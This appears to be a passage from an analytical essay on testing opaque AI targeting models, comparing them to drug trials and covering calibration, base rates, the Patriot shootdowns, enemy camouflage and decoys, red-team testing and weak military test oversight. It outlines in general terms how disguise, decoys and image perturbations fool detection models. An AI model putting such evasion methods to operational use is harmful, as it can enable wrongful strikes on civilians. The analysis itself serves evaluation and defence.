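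Boothby leaves the question open, but he expects governments to treat trust as a matter of degree and set a threshold for each use, based on what the system does and how bad its mistakes could be. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force would probably require a high or very high score. This standard differs from the one in the argument, because a model could make fewer mistakes than exhausted analysts and still fall below the threshold.

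A defender would reply that the analysts fall short of it too. Boothby answers that people's mistakes are easier to learn from. Investigators can usually find out what a person saw and believed, as they did after the attack on the Afghan girls, and change procedures to prevent a repeat. With an opaque model, they may not be able to find the cause in time, or at all.

This could eventually outweigh a model's lead in accuracy. Suppose analysts make 50 wrongful identifications in the first month and a model would make 40. If investigations cut the analysts' figure by 10 per cent a month and the model never improves, the analysts will make fewer than the model by the fourth month, about 36. But engineers can sometimes correct a model by retraining it on its mistakes, even if they don't understand why it made them, and install the correction everywhere at once. Boothby's point is strongest where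 mistakes are rare or hard to confirm, since engineers then have few examples to retrain on.

He also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, and to test for all of them. That is probably impossible for a complex model. Computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue that nobody can list every situation in which such a system may fail.

### What the law expects commanders to foresee

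*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) quotes that argument as part of its case that fully opaque weapons could violate the law of armed conflict. Many of the law's rules depend on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do, though the law doesn't mention opacity or require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had.

Before adopting a weapon, a state has to make sure that its forces can direct it at military targets. Before an attack, a commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. This requires a reasonable idea of how the weapon will behave in that place, around those people, and with an enemy trying to disrupt it. After a violation, the state has to find the cause and prevent it from happening again, and courts may have to decide whether someone is guilty. Opacity could protect the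 people responsible, because a user who could not have foreseen the result may escape punishment.

Kwik and Van Engers want developers to make the model interpretable while they are building and testing it, so that they can find its weaknesses and write simple instructions about when not to use it. Under this proposal, commanders wouldn't be expected to study explanations on the battlefield. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them.

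They largely agree with Wood on timing, but go further by treating some interpretability as a legal requirement. They concede that a better-performing model might save more lives, and that lawyers still have to work out how to balance performance against interpretability. Their conclusion covers only models that remain fully opaque, so it does not rule out a model that its developers can partly interpret and whose testers have found where it fails.

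Sullivan thinks commanders need reasons as well. He accepts that a model may identify targets more accurately than people, but the law also requires commanders to verify that a target is military, which they can hardly do without knowing what information led to the nomination. This problem is more serious for some tasks than others. An analyst who sees a box around a missile launcher can check the image, much as Chan's doctor independently confirms a model's suggestion. If a model nominates a man because of his phone records, there may be nothing comparable to check. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for object detectors than for models that score people.

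### The features that need checking

Most of these disputes are about whether we can learn enough about later use from test results. The table lists the seven features that justify prescribing a drug with an unknown mechanism, each beside its military counterpart.

| Feature of drug use | Military counterpart | Does it need checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the relevant population | Tests on realistic targets that compare people using the model with people working alone | Yes |
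| Fixed dose and indication | One version of the model, used for one task | Yes, again after every update |
| Stable biology | Targets that keep the same appearance and behaviour | Yes, because the enemy has a reason to change them |
| Monitoring | Someone compares each identification with other evidence before the strike | Yes; in terminal guidance nobody can do this for the last output |
| A chance to stop | Someone can call off the attack in time | Yes; after impact nobody can reverse it |
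| Consent | None from the people at risk | Its absence is clear, but we need to check whether another protection can replace it |
| Surveillance | Investigators find wrongful strikes and trace them to the model | Yes |

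## Compare the test conditions with the conditions of use

Doctors can read on a drug's label which patients and which illness its trials covered. Commanders need the same information about a targeting model, because a change of terrain, weather or camera can ruin its accuracy. American models that had become fairly good at finding objects in the desert failed in the Philippines, and later in the snow in Ukraine.

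### Write the indication

An indication for a targeting model should list the conditions that testers held fixed and how far they varied the others. Here is an indication for a hypothetical model that detects missile launchers, with examples of uses that fall outside it.

| Item | Tested conditions | Off-label use |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Two types of wheeled launcher, undamaged | A third type, or a launcher that has lost its tube |
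| Sensor | Colour camera on one type of drone, 30 to 60 degrees below the horizontal | A thermal camera, or a satellite directly overhead |
| Terrain | Sand and gravel desert | Farmland, forest or a town |
| Weather | Daylight, clear or hazy | Rain, snow or a dust storm |
| Season | May to September | January, when shadows are longer |
| Density of civilians | Up to five civilian vehicles per square kilometre | A market town, or a road full of refugees |
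| Version | 4.2 | 4.3, even if the supplier calls the update minor |

The indication should also give the sensitivity and specificity testers measured under these conditions, and the number of cases behind each figure. It should list civilian density separately because every lorry or bus is another object the model could mistake for a launcher, and a mistake in a crowded place kills more people.

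An indication is harder to write for a large language model that ranks targets. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly. An indication would have to specify which questions commanders may ask the model and which data it may use. It would also lapse with every new release, and the Pentagon's current strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release.

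### Notice when a use is off-label

A doctor usually knows when a prescription is off-label, because the doctor knows the patient's age and illness. An analyst looking at a yellow box on a screen may not know what images the testers used.

Software could do part of the checking. Each image normally comes with a record of the sensor, camera angle, place and time, so a program can compare these with the indication and mark any detection that falls outside it. New kinds of object are harder to catch, because a model scores whatever it is shown and nobody may know yet that the enemy has brought in a different launcher. Analysts would therefore have to label a sample of images themselves every day and compare their labels with the model's, much as hospitals have to test a sepsis model on their own patients.

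The US Department of Defense has a comparable rule for autonomous weapons. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside its earlier approval. Whether a change triggers a review therefore depends on how precisely officials wrote that approval. If they approved a weapon for "land operations", it could move from desert to forest without another review.

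This rule also covers only autonomous weapons, not software that suggests targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system. It also notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, so the wording may have changed since.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The figures of 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for people come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York's Kyiv Independent article, *NYT* (2024), applies them to identifying tanks and adds that Maven scored only 30 per cent in snow. Later accounts are less specific. Kane and Chaudhry, who trace the figures to evaluations with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, apply them to objects in general. Air Force Times puts Maven below 30 per cent in "adverse conditions", such as bad weather or poor visibility. None of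 these accounts gives the number of other vehicles that Maven mistook for tanks, which a commander would also need to know.

No newer comparison with human analysts is public. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that nobody outside the programme could tell whether the gap had closed, widened or reversed. Engineers have had more than two years to improve the models since Bloomberg's report, so its figures are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy. The drop in accuracy in snow still shows how much one model's performance could vary with the weather.

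Katrina Manson, who covers military technology for Bloomberg, found similar drops while researching her 2026 book on Maven. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the models couldn't recognise objects in snow. Manson told The Wire China that they also failed on tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they couldn't be used to assess the damage from earlier strikes.

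Detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent. They began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models, but retraining took time. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and a force with none from the new theatre would have to fight the opening days of a war with a model that performs badly there.

Maven's developers thought comparisons with analysts were partly unfair, because an algorithm can search far more territory than people can, and people can then check what it finds. Speed can also protect civilians. Shortly before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A model that misses many tanks may still be worth using as a first search if people have time to check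 its detections.

### The model's confidence may not fall

A model can report high confidence in unfamiliar conditions even when it is usually wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental program had performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Engineers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was about 90 per cent.

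The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the test can't show how much each change contributed to the failure. People often blame the new angle, and it may well have been the main cause. Simpson blamed the training data, which are hard to get because foreign missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians or streetlights.

Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

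$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 100 of them are wrong. At the accuracy Simpson described, 750 would be wrong. A neural network can be this overconfident because ordinary training does nothing to lower its score for an image unlike any in the training set. Letting analysts act only on scores above 0.9 would therefore give little protection in new conditions. Today's detectors may be much better calibrated than that experimental program, but testers would have to confirm this in each setting.

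### Test sets contain too many targets

Suppose that a new model's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 per cent, in testing and in the field. Its testers used 1,000 images, half of which showed targets. The model flagged 475 of the 500 targets and 25 of the 500 other objects, so its positive predictive value was 95 per cent.

A commander now uses the model on 10,000 objects, of which 200 are targets. It flags 190 of the targets and 490 (5 per cent) of the other 9,800 objects.

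$$\text{PPV} = \frac{190}{190 + 490} \approx 28 \text{ per cent}$$

As with the blood test, only the prevalence has changed, yet nearly three quarters of the flagged objects are not targets. Testers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, so that each unit can calculate the positive predictive value for its own area.

To get the value back up to 95 per cent, the model could flag only ten of the 9,800 other objects, which requires a specificity of about 99.9 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of false alarms was below 0.1 per cent, testers would need to run the model on roughly 3,000 objects that are not targets without a single false alarm. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in a test of that size would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent.

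Real detectors can produce false alarms on this scale. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. That would be 1,000 wrong detections in an area of 100 square kilometres. If the area held 100 tanks and Maven found 60 of them, fewer than 6 per cent of its detections would be right.

### The Patriot shootdowns

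The Patriot air-defence system had been in service for 19 years when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and it did its main job well there. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

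The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, its programmed criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world.

After that, commanders kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing, but they left the system in automatic mode. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18.

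Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its control logic came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there may be many friendly aircraft. Early studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use it. The Army did use the mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, and it came out of the war trusting the mode too much.

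In 2003 the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for these conditions. The board also blamed the very poor performance of the radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, a problem already seen in many exercises.

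We can roughly estimate Patriot's specificity by treating each sortie as one chance to make a mistake. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005 per cent, so the specificity was above 99.99 per cent. But two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 per cent rate unacceptable.

Engineers had written Patriot's rules and could say what the rules assumed, so it wasn't opaque in the way a neural network is. That is why Hawley and his colleagues could warn about the automatic mode some 20 years before the shootdowns. The Army had this knowledge but did not act on it, so understanding a system is not enough to keep people from using it in the wrong conditions.

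### What a known mechanism would add

Knowing how something works helps us predict which changes will matter. Doctors who know how the kidneys handle lithium can predict that a low-salt diet is dangerous for someone taking it, and they have no reason to worry about the patient's eye colour. Engineers can predict that snow on the ground will hardly affect an anti-radiation missile, but a civilian transmitter on a frequency close to a radar's might.

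Nobody can write such a list for an opaque detector with much confidence. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a model's performance can fall rapidly after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Varied training data may not prevent this. In their example, a model is trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. As engineers keep adjusting it to do well in the European tests, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, because it isn't tested there.

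Testers can recover some of the missing knowledge by experiment. They can photograph the same launcher on sand, grass and snow, then from several angles, changing one thing at a time. If accuracy holds on every background but drops at steep angles, they can put a limit on the angle in the indication without knowing why it matters.

The number of combinations soon becomes a problem. Three sensors, five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and four seasons make 240 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 objects that are not targets would require 720,000 objects, and testers might have to repeat the work after an update. Statisticians can reduce the number by testing a well-chosen selection of combinations and estimating the rest. That works if the factors combine predictably, so that a model that works in snow and at steep angles also works when the two occur together. A known mechanism could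 give testers a reason to believe this, but with an opaque model they have to assume it or test it.

Simulation can extend the range of tests. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, says that live tests across all combat scenarios are "simply not feasible". It recommends simulation, provided testers keep checking the simulated results against physical tests. Those checks are especially important for opaque detectors, because a simulated forest may look perfect to a person but lack some texture that the model relies on.

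Wider testing can replace much of what we would learn from knowing the mechanism, as long as testers can list the relevant conditions and reproduce them. It does little to reveal failures under conditions that nobody thought to list. For example, models meant to find tanks reached Ukraine unable to recognise tanks without turrets, which are common on a battlefield.

### Settings that match their tests

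A defender of opaque models can reply that some military settings are narrow enough to test thoroughly. Warships at sea, for example, are large, come in a limited number of classes, and appear against a background that is mostly water. A navy could photograph every class it expects to meet, in most kinds of weather, and use the model only in a patch of ocean with little civilian traffic. The test conditions might then match the conditions of use about as closely as they do for many drugs.

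Narrow use also makes mistakes easier to notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Cropsey, an Air Force official, thinks operators can still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like in restricted uses. They can question an odd result even if they can't follow how the model produced it.

The evidence from the sea is mixed so far. Manson told The Wire China that in 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. It later showed General Caine a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. She also learned that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. On a vessel with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interfere with tracking. A tester who used only clean images would have missed that problem, but spray is easy to add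 to a test once someone has thought of it.

People can also misidentify things at sea. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. The incident shows that aircraft can be hard to identify even over the sea, though it isn't evidence against models that recognise ships.

Patriot is the more serious problem for the defender. Kane and Chaudhry describe it as a mature, narrowly scoped system with decades of testing behind it, and it still failed. Its task was narrow, but the Army operated it in crowded airspace using a mode designed for empty space. The defender's reply therefore holds only if someone also limits the conditions in which the system is used.

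The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator. In a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre notes that the directive used to require testing to "ensure" such behaviour, but the version issued that year requires only "sufficient confidence" in it. A ship-hunting drone could follow the same rule for every condition listed in its indication, and turn back when fog comes down or when it drifts towards a ferry harbour.

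## Allow for an enemy who changes what the model sees

Enemy commanders who learn that a targeting model recognises their trucks have good reason to change how the trucks look. If they succeed, the error rate that testers measured no longer applies. Lithium trials do not have this problem, because bipolar disorder does not change in response to them.

An enemy can try several changes to what the model sees and keep whichever one the model handles worst. Snow or a new camera lowers accuracy only by accident, and accuracy lost to snow recovers in spring. The enemy also has more reason to repaint its trucks when the detector finds most of them, so it can respond to a good model with changes that make the model's high test score out of date. Armies now plan for such deception. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a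 primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

An enemy can hide its vehicles, put out decoys, or make its forces look like civilians. Each does something different to the error rate.

### Hiding

Camouflage lowers a model's sensitivity without changing its false-alarm rate. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. According to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. TWZ took this as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that compare a camera's view with stored images. In the remarks it quotes, however, Moore doesn't name Russia or say how much accuracy the models lost.

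In late May 2026, Russian trucks began appearing with black-and-white stripes, much like the "dazzle" paint on First World War warships. A Russian blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI in the last phase of its flight, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Nobody has published evidence that the stripes work. One blogger doubted that they do, and Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, pointed out that paint offers little protection from a thermal camera, which detects engine heat. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), a Ukrainian drone commander says the stripes make no difference, but he gives no figures and would be unlikely to admit it if they did.

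Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, not a test result, but he was admitting a weakness in the kind of product he sells. He also said that it works well in massive offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged. A test on undisguised vehicles may therefore predict a model's performance fairly well for the first days of a surprise attack but poorly for the months after it.

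Engineers can retrain a model on the new appearance, but this takes time and has its own risks. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, but he says in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that engineers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles. The enemy can then change the paint again. Moore complained about the same problem, spending six months on tyres only to see something else on the wings the next day.

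The stripes might even help the drones. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* suggests that engineers could train a drone to hunt for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan is more cautious, because a model trained too heavily on one pattern may start to flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian van.

### Decoys

Decoys add objects that the model wrongly flags, while the real targets stay as easy to find as before. The false-alarm rate from testing doesn't cover decoys, because testers measured it on ordinary objects, not objects built to look like targets.

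Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at its air bases. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that it has also put mannequins in trenches. Its most numerous decoys are foam and wooden drones that fly alongside armed ones, each fitted with a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar. They reportedly make up half of some swarms, according to Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

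These decoys mainly make the defender waste missiles and attention. They endanger civilians only if the enemy places them near civilians. It is also uncertain how well they fool learned models. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says he has proposed that they affect automated classifiers but has not observed it. He expects a new decoy to work best when it first appears, before engineers have confirmed examples to train on.

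### Looking like civilians

In June 2026 observers in Crimea photographed a Russian military truck freshly painted blue to resemble a civilian dump truck, though it still had military number plates. Militarnyi's *Russians Use Civilian Cars to Deliver Fuel to Frontline Troops* (2026) adds that, according to a Ukrainian monitoring group, a Russian command had ordered the large-scale use of civilian-looking vehicles to carry fuel. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian strikes emptied Russia’s refineries* (2026) reports that Russian forces also hid plastic fuel tanks under the load in grain trucks. These reports all come from Ukrainian sources, and Russia makes similar accusations. Russian state broadcaster RT's *Солдаты ВСУ маскируются под гражданских и ездят на велосипедах за провизией* (2026) cites an artillery officer who says Ukrainian soldiers put on shorts and ride bicycles to fetch petrol and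 food.

The law of war allows camouflage and decoys. It forbids fighters from posing as civilians to kill or capture opponents, but it still protects real civilians when an enemy breaks that rule.

This disguise does the most damage to a model because changing the model helps less as the disguise improves. If a fuel truck looks exactly like a grain truck, a model that works from images has to flag both or neither. Retraining doesn't solve this, and even the training labels become doubtful, since the people who label the images can't tell the trucks apart either.

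### What disguise does to the share of correct flags

Suppose an area contains 50 hostile vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones. In testing, a model detected 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of civilian ones. The enemy then disguises its vehicles, and detection falls to 20 per cent.

The operators notice they are finding far fewer targets, so they lower the score at which the model flags a vehicle until it again detects 80 per cent of hostile vehicles. But many civilian vehicles score in the same range, so the false-alarm rate rises to 10 per cent.

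| Situation | Hostile vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 47.5 | 50 | 49% |
| Disguise | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 40 | 500 | 7% |

The disguise alone makes the operators miss targets but puts no more civilians on the list. The number of civilian vehicles flagged rises tenfold only when the operators respond by changing the threshold, even though the civilians have done nothing differently. An operator who watches only the detection rate would think the new threshold had nearly solved the problem.

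The other tactics fit the same arithmetic. If the enemy leaves its vehicles undisguised but puts out 50 decoys, and the model flags 40 of them, the share of correct flags falls from 49 to about 35 per cent. If the enemy makes its vehicles indistinguishable from civilian ones, the model flags both at the same rate *r*, and the threshold no longer matters:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{50r}{50r + 5{,}000r} \approx 1 \text{ per cent}$$

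That is no better than picking vehicles at random.

People can also lower a threshold by changing a rule. On 8 July 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, declared that Russian truck drivers carrying cargo along the land route to Crimea were legitimate targets. He said his forces had hit more than 360 of them that week, according to Euromaidan Press. He may have had good evidence that the route mainly supplied the army. But a rule based on the route catches more disguised fuel trucks because it covers every cargo driver there, including those carrying only grain.

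### Why an average gives no upper limit

A targeting model's test score, like a diagnostic model's, is an average over the cases that testers happened to collect. Let *p(d)* be the share of past cases with appearance *d*, and *e(d)* the model's error rate on that appearance. Then

$$\bar{e} = \sum_d p(d)\, e(d) \le \max_d e(d)$$

The test estimates the average error on the left-hand side. An enemy who can choose the appearance pushes the error rate towards the worst-case error on the right-hand side, which may be far higher. Suppose testers include 100 appearances in equal numbers, and the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time on 99 of them and every time on the last. Its average error is about 2 per cent, but if the enemy paints every truck in the last pattern, its error is 100 per cent. Collecting more images of the same 100 appearances would make the estimate of the average more precise,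 but the model would still fail on the last pattern.

Enemies may not know which paint pattern works, and paint costs money and gets covered by mud. But they can learn by trial and error, because they can see which trucks come back.

Computer scientists have known since 2013 that someone with access to a neural network can calculate changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make the network mislabel it. Such changes are harder to produce on a real vehicle, where distance and light interfere, and the reports from Ukraine describe much cruder methods. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label, but a tyre on a wing changes the image by far more than that.

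### Testing by an opposing team

An average doesn't show how the model will perform when an enemy changes what it sees, so testers can have an opposing team, often called a red team, try to make the model fail. They should give the team at least as much knowledge of the model as an enemy could get, including by capturing a drone. The team should also try to make the model flag civilian vehicles, because an enemy may gain from provoking a wrongful strike.

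When the team succeeds, it has shown that a particular disguise works, and it can record how long the disguise took to find and how much it cost. If two people with a few tins of paint can defeat a detector in an afternoon, commanders should assume that the enemy will too. Engineers can then retrain the model and let the team try again, which also shows how quickly they can fix it.

When the team fails, the result is much weaker. The worst error rate among the disguises it tried, a set *T*, can only be a lower limit on the true worst case:

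$$\max_{d \in T} e(d) \le \max_{d} e(d)$$

If a skilled team with full access to the model fails to fool it for six months, that is still good evidence that no cheap disguise is easy to find. But the team works for the same side as the engineers and may share their assumptions about what a truck can look like, whereas the enemy has years to search and much more at stake. If the mechanism were known, the team could at least work out where to look. For example, anyone who knows that an anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals can see that switching off the radar or setting up a false transmitter might defeat it.

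### Antibiotics

Antibiotics are one large class of drugs whose targets adapt. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a randomised trial of streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 treated with bed rest alone. After five years, 32 and 35 had died. The bacteria in most of the patients on streptomycin had become resistant, and most of the early benefit was gone.

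Doctors still use antibiotics and trials, but they no longer treat one trial as a permanent answer. They now also rely on three other things.

Doctors learn from surveillance when a drug is failing. In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, for gonorrhoea, because samples from clinics around the country showed that resistance was spreading. A hospital laboratory can also grow a patient's bacteria and test drugs on them, usually within a few days.

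Restricting a model's use slows the enemy's adaptation to it. The World Health Organization lists some antibiotics as reserve drugs, for infections that other antibiotics can't treat. A force could similarly hold back its best model so that the enemy has no chance to study it, though the force's own operators would then get little practice with it.

Knowledge of mechanism helps most when resistance appears. Many bacteria resist penicillin with an enzyme that breaks open part of the molecule. Because chemists knew this, they could look for a substance that blocks the enzyme. They found clavulanic acid, which doctors now give with amoxicillin, a relative of penicillin. Doctors also give several tuberculosis drugs at once because they know that resistance arises through rare mutations. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in a million resists the second, only about one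 in a trillion resists both.

Antibiotics therefore show that trial evidence can still be useful when the target adapts. They are a poor precedent for relying on trial evidence alone, because doctors depend more on knowing how a drug works and how it fails here than anywhere else in medicine. Engineers with an opaque detector know that tyres cause it to make errors, but they don't know whether that's because the tyres hide the outline of the wing, so they can't predict what the next cover will do. An enemy can also plan its changes, while bacteria adapt through chance mutation and selection.

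### Deception works on people too

A defender of targeting models can fairly object that the enemy also deceives analysts. In January 2025 Maurin, then at a Ukrainian command post, pretended over the radio to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later a drone showed soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, so the Ukrainians knew who held it. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in plain view near well-hidden real ones, to mislead drone operators.

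Software may sometimes do better. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, if engineers keep supplying new data from the field. One Ukrainian software maker told the Kyiv Independent that his product had raised a brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent, partly because it keeps recognising a target that passes through shadow. The figure is preliminary and comes from the seller, and it doesn't measure whether the drones had identified their targets correctly.

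A useful comparison therefore measures how often analysts and models are fooled and how soon they recover. An officer can warn every analyst about striped trucks in one radio message, while a model may need thousands of new images. Once engineers have retrained the model, though, they can install the correction on every drone, and it won't fade over time.

Suppose a new disguise makes analysts misjudge 40 per cent of vehicles for the first three days and 10 per cent after that. The model misjudges 20 per cent for 30 days, until engineers retrain it, and 5 per cent after that. If the enemy changes the disguise every 90 days, the model misjudges 10 per cent of vehicles on average and the analysts 11 per cent. If the enemy changes it every 30 days, the model misjudges 20 per cent and the analysts 13 per cent.

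Analysts can also use evidence that paint doesn't affect. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian drones filmed military crates being loaded onto trucks with civilian markings and then tracked the trucks. A detector that processes one image at a time would have detected only a civilian truck.

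## Examine who ran the tests and whether errors are found afterwards

Drug companies pay for and run most of the trials of their own products, so patients' main protection is the FDA's power to demand a company's data, reanalyse them and refuse to approve the drug. No office in the US military has comparable power over a targeting model. It is also often impossible to tell after a strike whether the model was right, whereas doctors usually find out whether a patient relapsed.

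### The two systems step by step

The table compares a drug and a targeting model at each of seven steps. The military column draws mainly on *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, and on Kane and Chaudhry.

| Step | New drug in the United States | Targeting model in the US military |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the trial | The manufacturer, though the FDA can block an unsafe plan | Vendors design their own benchmarks; military testers plan operational tests |
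| Who runs it | Doctors whom the manufacturer pays | Contractors and government staff during development; government staff in operational tests |
| What testers compare it with | A placebo or another treatment | Usually the system's written requirements; one comparison with analysts is public |
| What they measure | Relapses, deaths and other effects on patients, or sometimes a marker | In the public figures, correct identification of objects |
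| Who can read the result | The FDA sees individual patients' records and publishes its reviews of approved drugs | Often only people with a security clearance |
| Who can refuse approval | The FDA | The department that wants the system |
| How later harm comes to light | Manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days; doctors and patients may report too | Troops, residents and journalists report suspected harm, and the military decides what to investigate |

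Companies must also register most drug trials in a public database and name the main outcome in advance, so they can't easily switch to a more flattering one later. Congress didn't require this until 2007. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues showed why it was needed by comparing the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published journal articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have believed that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51 per cent.

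Turner could work this out only because the FDA had the complete set of trials. If an AI vendor runs ten benchmarks and shows the Pentagon the best three, nobody outside the company can calculate the equivalent of the 51 per cent.

### Testing in the US military

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The services' own test agencies run the tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. A major programme can't go into full production before that report, but the Pentagon may go ahead even if the report is negative.

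In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Kane and Chaudhry write that he cut its staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to comply. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that vendors update every few months.

Carroll Quade, the acting director, signed the office's latest annual report in March 2026. DOT&E plans to use more of contractors' test data and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, development and operational testing. This could be sensible, since the FDA also relies on manufacturers' data and early involvement lets testers find faults while they are cheap to fix. But the FDA has the staff to reanalyse the data it receives, while DOT&E has lost half its staff and may have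 to accept more of a contractor's conclusions without reanalysis. Quade writes that DOT&E has kept its objectivity and independence.

GAO criticised military testing for a different reason. It found that the Pentagon's policies mostly do not require programmes to involve testers early, test in repeated cycles or keep asking users for feedback. The policies for software and urgent purchases were better on these points than those for the major programmes that take up most of the money. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully agreed with seven. The audit covered weapons in general, so it isn't evidence about any particular targeting model.

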